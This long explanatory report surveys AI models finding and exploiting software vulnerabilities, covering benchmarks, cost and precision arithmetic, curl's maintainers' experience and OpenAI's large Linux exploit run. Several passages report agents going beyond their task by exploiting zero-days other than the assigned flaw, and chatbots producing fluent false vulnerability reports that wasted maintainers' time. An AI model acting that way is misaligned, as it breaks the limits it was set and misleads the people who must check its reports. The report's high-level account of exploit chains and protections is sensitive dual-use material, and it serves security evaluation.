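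Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzers. The model read the code, picked out suspicious places and wrote small programs that generated test inputs. The fuzzer then varied those inputs, including failed ones that had come close to triggering a flaw. In three systems, the fuzzer also reported back to the model which parts of the code the inputs had reached.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37%. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws. The average cost per task was about $152.

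The final ranking is a poor guide to technique. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, but most of that gap arose because several rival systems broke down partway through. Zhang, Park and colleagues therefore ran a separate laboratory test of ordinary fuzzers, with no language model, on each planted flaw. They repeated the test three times, with up to six hours per entry point each time.

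| Language | Planted flaws | Solved by fuzzing alone | Solved only by the finalists' systems | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |

Fuzzing alone solved more than half of the flaws, but six of the seven systems each solved between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone missed. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the language models, because three of those six systems added little else to basic fuzzing.

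Of the 22 extra flaws, 15 were in recent code changes, which show an agent roughly where to look. Two teams also built fuzzers that steer towards a chosen piece of code, but these found no flaws in the changes beyond those the other teams found. Other flaws required an input in a complicated format, such as a spreadsheet, or one that the program would decompress or decode before it reached the faulty line. Random edits usually break such an input, but a model can read the decoding code and write an input that decodes correctly.

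One project contained the same overflow five times in a single large function. Three systems used variant search for repair: their models recognised the repeated mistake and fixed every copy, including ones the systems had never managed to trigger.

Two of the seven flaws that no one found required several cryptographic steps in a row, and the models' small errors accumulated. Others were in a component that reads PDF files, where one easily triggered flaw kept stalling the fuzzers before they could reach the others.

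### Model or scaffold

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, any company that builds a better programming model will probably also make it better at finding flaws, whether or not it wants to. Anthropic rules out only deliberate training, so the model could still have learned a great deal about security from the public record of flaws.

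Others give the scaffold more of the credit. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, who founded a company called AISLE whose own system searches for vulnerabilities, tested small, cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had showcased. One flaw was in the operating system FreeBSD, where a function copies up to 400 bytes from a network message into a space that holds 96. All eight models tested found the overflow when given that function and some background about it. A flaw in OpenBSD was much harder, and only the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole chain. Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

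After a reader asked how the models would judge FreeBSD's repaired code, Fort gave six of them the fixed function three times each. Only GPT-OSS-120b recognised it as safe every time, and three models reported a vulnerability in every run. Those three models' correct answers on the original code are much less impressive, because they gave the same answer when the code was fixed.

Fort had also told the models where to look. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which makes a static analyzer, tested how much this mattered by giving five models the whole file and asking them to find the vulnerability. Each test was run eight times. On the OpenBSD file, Claude Opus 4.6 named the wrong function in all eight attempts. When given only the right function, it described two of the flaw's three elements in seven attempts and all three in one. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all eight attempts even when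 given only that function. Results also depend on the set-up. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 found the same flaw in all three runs for another company, Vidoc, while GPT-5.4 missed it each time.

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection with a very simple scanner that examines every file in a program. A cheap model writes a short security briefing on each file, uses it to look for flaws, and then puts its findings through several rounds of sceptical review. The scanner cannot run code or plan its own search. It produced hundreds of reports on the FreeBSD kernel, which has about 35,000 files. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, one of which a FreeBSD maintainer soon confirmed. This scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the tests cost less than $100 in total.

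Both companies gave GPT-5.4 the complete file with the known FreeBSD flaw. The model identified the faulty function in two of eight attempts with Semgrep's plain request, and detected the flaw in all three attempts inside Fort's scanner. The samples are tiny, and Fort had tuned the scanner's instructions for memory-safety flaws in C, but the difference suggests that even a simple scaffold can help a lot. Fort also concedes that the scanner would probably miss many of the more complex logic flaws that AISLE's full system has found.

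An article from APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, supports Fort's position. It describes a workflow for finding flaws that reproduced Anthropic's published results and found new zero-days with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. These experiments show that not every such discovery required Mythos Preview, but they are less informative about how much a better model would have added.

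Galea Curmi and Wilde's comparison is better suited to that question, and neither works for a company in the dispute. All 24 pairings used the same scanner and detailed instructions. The weakest model confirmed 11.5 security flaws per run, and the strongest, GLM-5.3, confirmed 121. Changing the guidance raised any one model's yield by a factor of at most 2.3. Across the whole range, the choice of model therefore mattered more than the guidance, although some models also ran in different agent programs.

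Among the better models, price did not predict results well. Qwen 3.8, a small 27-billion-parameter model, found 96 flaws per run at $0.37 each, while GPT-5.5 found 86.5 at $1.25 each. No model came close to finding all 265 known flaws. Two runs of GLM-5.3 found 160, and 38 flaws were each found by only one model. A team may therefore do better with several cheap models than with a single expensive one.

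The gap between models widens when an agent must also trigger a deeply buried flaw. For *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and two browser engines, programs with millions of lines of code. They argue that many earlier benchmarks are too easy because they give the agent a narrow entry point built for fuzzing, where it can succeed by altering bytes. In their tasks, the agent has to work out how to drive the whole program into the faulty state. GPT-5.5 did this for 58% of the flaws, while the open-weight GLM-5 did it for only 13, or about 4%. The two models ran in different agent programs, which may account for some of the difference.

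The experiments suggest that cheap models can recognise many flaws once a scaffold has given them the right code. Stronger models are most valuable when the flaw is subtle or the agent has to prove it in a very large program.

### Whether models recall known flaws

A model trained on the advisory for a flaw could identify that flaw from memory, without analysing any code. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that high scores on standard security benchmarks may reflect such recall, because the test cases have been public for years. It also cites research in which models did substantially worse on flaws from real projects than on artificial test cases.

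Carlini and colleagues answer that zero-days avoid the problem, because the training data can't have described a flaw nobody knew about. This is a good argument that the model isn't recalling that particular flaw. It may well have read about a similar one elsewhere, but a human auditor who spots an old mistake in new code is doing the job properly, and it seems fair to judge a model by the same standard. The argument also applies to GPT-OSS-120b's success with the OpenBSD flaw, since OpenAI released that model in 2025, months before the flaw became public.

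Other researchers have built tests around flaws that could not have been described in the models' training data. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote new flaws, and ZeroDayBench, a benchmark that Galea Curmi and Wilde describe, tests whether agents can find and patch 22 novel critical flaws. Their own study used a product whose source code was public but whose flaws were not. The models may have been trained on that code, but not on descriptions of its flaws.

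Two further studies looked directly for signs of memorization. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) split 834 Linux kernel samples into those from before 2025 and newer ones that the models could not have seen. The models did not do measurably better on the older samples. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave three models only the names of test cases from a public benchmark and asked which were vulnerable. All three were right about half the time, as expected from guessing.

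*Sifting the Noise* also tested how well an agent could separate real flaws from false alarms in five C and C++ projects. The flaws dated from 10 to 12 months after the model's training ended. The agent's F1 score, which falls when it accepts false alarms or rejects real flaws, was 95.5%. This task is easier than searching for flaws from scratch, because another tool had already marked the suspicious places.

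So models do not seem to depend on remembered answers, but their judgement can still be unsound. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, some models were heavily biased towards calling code vulnerable and others towards calling it safe. These biases appeared on both old and new samples, and extra training did not reliably correct them. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) examined models' explanations for their verdicts on memory flaws in C and C++, and found that some correct verdicts came with incorrect reasoning. Such errors were about as common on flaws published after the models' training as on older ones.

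## How checking and repeated attempts turn guesses into confirmed flaws

A model with unsound judgement can still produce reliable results if something else checks its guesses. In most kinds of work, that check is hard. Judging a legal argument or a business plan takes an expert, and it can take nearly as long as writing one. But for a large class of software flaws, a program called an oracle can automatically determine in seconds whether an attempt has succeeded. An agent with an oracle can therefore be wrong hundreds of times in a row and lose only computing time.

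### What a memory checker confirms

AddressSanitizer is an oracle for memory-safety flaws. Building a program with it adds a check to the program's memory accesses. The tool surrounds each piece of data with forbidden zones and marks memory that the program has already released. If the program touches either, AddressSanitizer stops it and prints the line of code responsible. The checks slow the program down, so developers normally use them only in testing.

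The ordinary version of the invented server keeps running when it receives a message with the word "hello" and a stated length of 10. In a version built with AddressSanitizer, the server stops as soon as it reads past the end of the word. This confirms the agent's hypothesis, and the error report shows exactly where the bad read occurred.

Carlini and colleagues consider such tools a perfect way to separate real memory bugs from invented ones. They sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real. They had also found no false positives in FFmpeg by the time they published their results on it.

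"Real" here means that the program made an invalid memory access during a test. An agent might write a small test program that calls the server's copying function directly with a length of 500, although the full server compares the two lengths before calling that function. AddressSanitizer would then report an invalid read that no user could cause. An error triggered by sending a message to the full server is better evidence. A test that passes proves little, because AddressSanitizer checks only the code that the test runs.

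### Why the false-alarm rate matters so much

Precision is the share of reported flaws that turn out to be real. It depends on three quantities:

- *r*, the share of candidates that are real
- *s*, the detection rate, or the share of real candidates that the check accepts
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, or the share of false candidates that the check also accepts

The formula is:

precision = *sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

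Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidate flaws, of which 50 are real and 950 are mistakes. If a reviewer, human or machine, accepts 90% of the real flaws and 10% of the mistakes, 140 reports get through and only 45 of them (32%) are real. If the reviewer accepts only 0.1% of the mistakes, about one gets through, and 98% of the accepted reports are real. Catching all 50 real flaws would help far less, raising the share to only 34% if the reviewer still accepted 10% of the mistakes.

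The scarcer the real flaws are, the stricter the check has to be:

| Share of candidates that are real | False-alarm rate 10% | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 31% | 82% |

*Precision of a check that accepts 90% of real flaws.*

A program tends to move down this table as its maintainers fix its flaws. A reviewer that worked well on neglected code can swamp the maintainers of a well-audited program with false reports, even though the reviewer is no worse than before.

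Measuring the detection rate requires code whose flaws are already known. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*, Mandiant wrote its own deliberately vulnerable programs to grade AVDH so that the models could not recall the answers. In real software, nobody knows how many flaws a search has missed, so Lbath and colleagues grade a system's correctness by its precision. That is a sensible choice, but a system can raise its precision by reporting only the findings most likely to be correct.

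### Measured precision and who measured it

| Reports | Share judged real | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| 112 Firefox bugs from Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | Firefox's developers, by Anthropic's account |
| Findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent | 96% | An outside security firm |
| Reports from the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on one product | 94.5% | Galea Curmi and Wilde |
| 1,752 Mythos Preview findings that the model rated high or critical | 90.6% | Six outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic |
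| 886 closed XBOW reports | 72% | The companies that received them, by XBOW's account |
| All reports to the curl project in 2025 | About 5% | curl's maintainers |

Lbath and colleagues, who collected most of these figures, note that XBOW's staff reviewed the agent's reports before submitting them. The 72% is therefore the combined precision of the agent and its reviewers, and the agent's own precision was probably lower.

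The Mythos figure comes from a larger set. By May 2026 the model had reported an estimated 23,019 flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, according to Anthropic. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found 1,587 to be real, but confirmed only 1,094, or 62% of those assessed, as high or critical. The model was much better at finding real flaws than at judging how serious they were. Agreement on severity had been higher in a smaller sample in April, when contractors gave 89% of 198 reports exactly the same rating as the model.

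Outsiders cannot check most of these results. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds something "fishy" in the data and objects that Anthropic has not released the details. Anthropic has published cryptographic fingerprints for some of the reports it is withholding until a fix exists, so people can later confirm that those reports existed in April. The fingerprints guard against invented successes, but they do not show how many of the remaining reports are wrong.

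curl's maintainers published their verdict on five findings from Mythos Preview. They confirmed one as a vulnerability, judged three to be false positives, and classed the other as an ordinary bug. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, considers the wider public record of Mythos findings consistent with curl's experience. Five findings are a tiny sample, and the formula predicts lower precision for heavily audited code like curl. But the case suggests that not every maintainer should expect the 90.6% figure.

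### curl's experience with AI reports

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed accounts of the reports it receives.

In April 2019 curl began paying rewards for vulnerabilities. Over the next five and a half years it received 477 reports, of which 73 described vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs and 311 described neither. Stenberg reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from about 15% to below 5% in 2025. Many of the new reports were "AI slop", fluent descriptions of flaws that did not exist. In a May 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Stenberg wrote that he had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help.

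Each report occupied three or four members of curl's security team for half an hour to three hours. If three people spend half an hour each, 20 reports take 30 hours of work. At a precision of 5%, one of those 20 reports is correct, so the team spends 30 hours per vulnerability. At a precision of 15%, it spends 10 hours. The people who sent the false reports had spent very little time on them.

Yet AI was already helping curl that year. Two companies, ZeroPath and AISLE, ran their tools on its code and reported 809 possible issues. About 15% led to fixes, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. These companies worked directly with the maintainers, while many people in the reward programme seem to have forwarded whatever a chatbot produced. Stenberg suspected the money attracted them, and curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

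The reports improved sharply in spring 2026. Their number doubled again, but the confirmed share returned to 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. Asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The end of the rewards probably drove away some careless reporters, but that alone would have reduced the number of reports and could hardly explain why there were so many more good ones.

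*curl on OSS-Scanner*, by Stenberg, describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that curl received in November 2026 from OSS-Scanner, a service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. The maintainers classed 5 as vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as no bug at all. The remaining report had the facts backwards, and its recommended change would have replaced correct code with code that contained the flaw. The batch's precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if ordinary bugs count too.

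The figure is low partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. But Stenberg also finds that AI tools are still bad at telling a vulnerability from a bug. Models try curl's many options in sequences no real application would use, until something unexpected happens. An oracle can confirm that it happened, but a maintainer still has to decide whether it could hurt anyone.

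A search can be worthwhile even if few of its findings are vulnerabilities. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic used OSS-Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. It was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. A malicious server could in principle have used the flaw to run its own code on the user's machine, though Stenberg thinks an attempt would most likely have caused only a crash. The report included a complete test environment that reproduced the flaw, and curl's team confirmed it within hours.

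Stenberg now considers made-up reports a solved problem. By October, every recent report had involved AI to some extent, and many came with a good proof of the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job. The difficulty is the number of accurate reports. In May, curl was receiving more than one a day, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure*, and handling them took almost all of his time. The project refused vulnerability reports throughout July so that its maintainers could recover. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) calls the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

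### Logic flaws and weaker checks

Of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by the time of a November post, Stenberg attributes 14 to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. AddressSanitizer, a memory checker, would have been little help with most of the other 67. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect way of confirming the model's reports for logic flaws.

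A tester can sometimes build an oracle for a single rule. In the hypothetical online shop, the tester creates accounts for two customers, Ana and Ben, and puts a random code word in one of Ben's invoices. If an agent logged in as Ana can retrieve the code word, the shop has let one customer read another's invoice. The test is reliable and takes little effort, but somebody has to state the rule first, because the same result might be correct behaviour if Ben had appointed Ana as his accountant.

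When nobody can write such a test, developers combine several weaker checks. OpenAI describes a search for variants of old flaws in which a model examines each candidate, two further checks by model judges remove likely false positives, and other steps remove duplicates. Security engineers then confirm the strongest findings by hand.

In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the first judge accepted 45 real flaws and 95 mistakes. If a second judge was equally good and its errors were independent, it would accept about 40 of those flaws and 10 of the mistakes, raising precision from 32% to about 81%. But two copies of the same model are likely to accept the same plausible but wrong arguments, so the second copy would probably add little.

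A successful test still leaves project-specific questions. VulnCheck lists several that maintainers are best placed to answer, such as whether outsiders can reach the affected component, whether someone has already found the flaw, and whether the problem falls outside what the project promises to protect. Human time therefore limits the search for logic flaws much sooner than the search for memory-safety flaws.

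### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A cheap, reliable check makes even an unlikely attempt worth repeating. If one run succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *k* independent runs all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000, or less than $20 a run on average. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues caution that this second figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Suppose each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw and cost $20:

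| Runs | Cost | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | 10% |
| 700 | $14,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 63% |
| 2,300 | $46,000 | 90% |
| 3,000 | $60,000 | 95% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's search would have missed the flaw more than a third of the time. A success costs $20,000 on average, which is the price of a run divided by *p*. Doubling a model's chance of success or halving the price of a run would halve that cost.

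The value of repeated attempts also depends on the quality of the check. A search that relies on rare successes needs an oracle, or a check that is nearly as reliable. Suppose 1,000 runs each produce one candidate flaw, and only one of the candidates is real. A reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 10% would accept about 100 mistakes, and the real flaw could easily get lost among them. With a rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would accept about one mistake.

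### Limits of the calculation

The estimate of 1 in 1,000 is based on one success, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the true chance is wide, from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. A 95% chance of finding the flaw would take about 540 runs and $11,000 at the favourable end of that range, and about 118,000 runs and $2.4 million at the other. Anthropic also chose this flaw for its announcement after the search had succeeded, and a flaw that all 1,000 runs missed would not appear in any figures.

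The runs were not equally likely to succeed either, because Anthropic assigns its agents to different files. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 runs went to the file with the flaw and one of them succeeded. Each run on that file would have roughly a 1 in 5 chance of finding the flaw, and five runs would find it 67% of the time. The other 995 runs would have had almost no chance, so a few more attempts on the right file would be worth far more than another thousand spread across the whole program.

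Runs of the same model can also miss the same flaws. For example, a model might have a 20% chance per run of finding each of five flaws in a program and no chance of finding another five. The average chance is 10%, so the formula predicts that 20 runs will find almost nine of the ten flaws, but they can never find more than five. This may have happened in Semgrep's test on the OpenBSD file, where Claude Opus 4.6 named the wrong function in all eight attempts. A different model or scaffold would probably help more than a ninth attempt.

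Even if a tool has no blind spots, repeated runs find fewer new flaws, because early runs find the easy ones and later runs mostly find them again. After the 809 reports in October 2025, Stenberg thought that the curl project had made most of the easy fixes and saw diminishing returns from further scans. In 2026, however, people found 81 vulnerabilities in curl. Some of these were probably in new code, and many more people were searching. But better tools must account for part of the increase, because they can find flaws that older tools had almost no chance of finding. AISLE's engineers alone found 35 vulnerabilities in curl over about a year.

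### Cost per confirmed flaw

Published costs vary enormously with the code and with what each search counted as a result:

| Search | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025 | About $152 per task | 54 planted flaws found and 43 fixed |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, spring 2026 | Under $20,000 | The 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings |
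| Mythos Preview on FFmpeg, spring 2026 | About $10,000 | The 16-year-old flaw and several other important ones |
| GPT-5.5 on one TypeScript product, October 2026 | $1.25 per flaw | 86.5 flaws per run |
| Qwen 3.8 on the same product, October 2026 | $0.37 per flaw | 96 flaws per run |

If "several dozen" means about 40, the OpenBSD search cost up to $500 per finding, hundreds of times as much as the searches of the TypeScript product. OpenBSD's developers have audited their code for decades, so the remaining flaws are rare and hard to find, and the higher cost doesn't mean Mythos Preview is poor value. The cost per flaw depends on the state of the code as well as on the model, and a flaw that costs little to find may be trivial.

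The price of a given search is falling quickly. Lbath and colleagues project that the cost of a validated finding will eventually fall by a factor of 4.7 a year, a rate taken from Epoch AI's research on the falling price of AI performance. At that rate, a search that costs $20,000 today would cost about $4,300 in a year and $900 in two. They also cite the security company RunSybil, which reported in June 2026 that it had reproduced top results from the AI Cyber Challenge with publicly available models and $600. Less than a year earlier, each finalist had received $50,000 to spend on language models, although the planted flaws were no longer new when RunSybil tried.

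Human checking is not getting cheaper nearly that fast, and for plentiful flaws the model is already the smallest expense. At the lower end of curl's experience, three people each spend half an hour on a report. If their time is worth $100 an hour, reading the report costs $150, about 400 times the cost of finding a flaw with Qwen 3.8.

An attacker can skip much of this work. Someone who needs only one way into a system does not have to rate the severity of every finding or explain it to a maintainer. They can try to exploit each flaw in turn until one works.

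## From a flaw to a working exploit

Many flaws only let an attacker crash the program. A crash can be harmful in itself, as with the OpenBSD flaw, which let outsiders bring machines down. But to read private data or take over a computer, the attacker must turn the error behind the crash into control over what the program does next. Until spring 2026, language models were poor at this step even when they were good at finding flaws.

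### Why a crash is not yet an attack

In the version of the invented server with a fixed space of 64 characters, a message of 200 random characters overwrites the neighbouring memory, where the server may keep the address of the code it will run next. Random characters are very unlikely to form a valid address, so the server crashes. An attacker needs to replace the stored address with the address of code that does something useful to them. To do that, they must know which part of the message overwrites the stored address and where the useful code is in memory.

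Modern systems have protections that make this difficult:

- A stack canary is a secret value that the program places in front of such an address. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the canary, and the program stops when the value is wrong.
- Address randomisation loads code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write.
- Another rule, often called W^X, prevents the processor from running instructions stored in memory that the program can write to. The attacker therefore can't simply put new code in the message.
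- A sandbox limits what a program can reach. Browsers run the code of web pages in one, so an attacker who takes over that code still can't open the user's files.

Attackers often need several flaws to get past these protections. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the Linux kernel, which loads at a random address. A flaw that lets an attacker write to the kernel's memory is of little use if the attacker doesn't know what is stored where. A second flaw that lets the attacker read memory can reveal this. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen Linux exploits by combining two, three or sometimes four flaws, and one of its browser exploits combined four. A flaw that looks minor on its own can therefore matter a great deal if it makes another flaw usable.

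Whether a flaw can be exploited also depends partly on luck. Mythos Preview built an exploit for the FreeBSD overflow that Fort later showed to small models. The overflow was in a file-sharing service, and the exploit gave anyone on the internet full control of the server. Two of the usual protections happened to be missing. FreeBSD did not randomise its kernel's address, and its compiler added canaries only to functions that held arrays of characters, while this function stored its data as whole numbers. The researchers say that from the source code alone they might have expected a canary to block the attack. Building the exploit showed that none did, which is why defenders also build exploits when they need to know how serious a flaw is.

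Another company had used Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but that model, unlike Mythos Preview, needed human guidance. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for exploits in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

### The Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests

Two of Anthropic's tests show how abruptly models improved. One used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Mozilla had fixed them all in version 148. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but did not complete an exploit.

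These are successful attempts, and many of them may have used the same flaw. The test also imitated the part of Firefox that runs web pages, but left out its sandbox and some of its other protections. A real attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to get from there to the user's computer.

The other test used about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. The models had to find the flaws themselves, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. The researchers graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over which code the program runs next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached step 1 in 150 to 175 cases and step 2 in about 100, but step 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at steps 1 and 2 and a handful at steps 3 and 4. It reached step 5 on ten fully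 patched targets.

Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many minor crashes as the older models, but the larger change was at the highest severity level, where the older models had no successes. Mythos Preview reached that level in only ten of 7,000 runs, or about one in 700. Most entry points in such heavily fuzzed software yielded nothing an attacker could use to take control.

Epoch AI, a research group outside Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion. Its review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because companies sharply increased their spending on searches when they gained access to it. Anthropic still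 uses both tests on newer models, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on them than Claude Opus 5.

### What exploit benchmarks measure

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results for Mythos Preview on three benchmarks. One of these, ExploitBench, comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd and contains 41 since-fixed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and automatic checks test for 16 abilities, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's code with the full powers of the V8 process. V8's own sandbox stays on during the test.

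Every model could reach or trigger the flaws. Among Anthropic's models, only Opus 4.6 and its successors made progress inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of it. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. No other model did this in the standard scaffold, though one did it with two flaws in a private scaffold.

Reliability also matters, because an attacker may get only one attempt. For one flaw in ExploitBench, the public exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. Its exploit used an approach that Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had once discussed with another expert. They had dismissed it as too complex.

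SCONE-bench tests whether agents can exploit smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Anthropic used 12 contracts that real attackers had robbed in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The agent had to find the flaw and steal the money in a simulation. With eight attempts per contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model. The dollar totals depend heavily on how much money a few contracts held, so the number of contracts exploited is a better measure of skill.

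*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the three, with 898 flaws that have since been fixed: 520 in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It must then run unauthorized code on a separate target and retrieve a secret stored there. To check that the agent used the assigned flaw, a second agent reads the record of its attempt.

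In the main experiment, each agent had one attempt at each flaw, lasting up to two hours, with the main protections switched off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
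| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |

*Flaws exploited with protections off → on.*

The protections blocked about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits and all of Opus 4.6's. Some are decades old and all are still very useful, but they are clearly not enough against the best models. The agents might have produced somewhat more working exploits against the protections if they had known from the start that these were on and had tried every flaw.

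Some models succeeded less often because they gave up early. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped after deciding that the flaw couldn't be exploited. It averaged 54 model calls per task, compared with 286 for Opus 4.6. When the time limit rose to six hours, Opus 4.6 had almost no new successes after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding them well after two hours.

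Agents also retrieved the secret by exploiting flaws other than the one they were assigned. Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 90 times, usually after noticing a more useful flaw near the assigned one. Less often, an agent decided that the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched the program for a new one. Wang and colleagues don't count these attempts as successes, even though the attacker's code ran.

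### Later scores and the October 2026 Linux run

Scores on ExploitGym have risen quickly. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for security work, has the highest published score, 48.5% (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%. Claude Mythos 5.2 exploited 341 of 869 flaws, or 39% (thezvi, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

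No model can reach 100%, because some of the flaws can't be exploited. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that an estimated 60–70% of them could give an attacker control with the protections off. If that is right, GPT-6 Cyber exploited roughly 70–80% of the exploitable flaws.

Part of the rise comes from changes in how companies run the test. GPT-5.5 exploited 13% of the flaws in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives almost 26% for the same model. OpenAI also removed the time limit for GPT-6 Astra, though it says this made little difference. A gap of a few percentage points between two companies' models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the improvement since May is too large to come from the set-up alone.

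Models may also have learned about old flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but only 39% on a new set of 20 severe V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Recall could explain some of this difference. The new test is also harder. It includes official releases of Chrome, and some of its flaws may not permit a full exploit, whereas every flaw in ExploitBench is known or strongly suspected to permit one. During the new test, the model found and used two zero-days, which it could not have learned about in training.

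In SEC-bench Pro, the collection of flaws in very large programs, an agent only has to trigger a flaw. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 85.4% of the tasks, compared with 58% for GPT-5.5 in Lee and colleagues' original tests. The benchmarks contain different flaws, but the gap between 85% on SEC-bench Pro and 42% on ExploitGym suggests that exploiting a flaw is still much harder than triggering it.

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI had agents find, trigger and exploit flaws in the latest Linux kernel in one large run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages. Agents first selected the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters most for security. Others found 2,308 possible flaws in that code within 12 hours, and a third group triggered 1,724 of them. Further agents then tried to exploit the most promising ones on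 machines with a normal Linux distribution's protections switched on. They produced 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. These exploits used 948 distinct flaws, of which 588 were previously unknown, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*.

The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploited flaw. In April, Mythos Preview had needed several thousand scans of the same kernel to produce far fewer exploits. The agents' reports still needed checking. In an early batch of 200 exploits, human reviewers found 20 that took control through a zero-day other than the assigned one. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an automatic check. All of these exploits require an account on the machine or some other way to run a program there.

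### How a published fix helps an attacker

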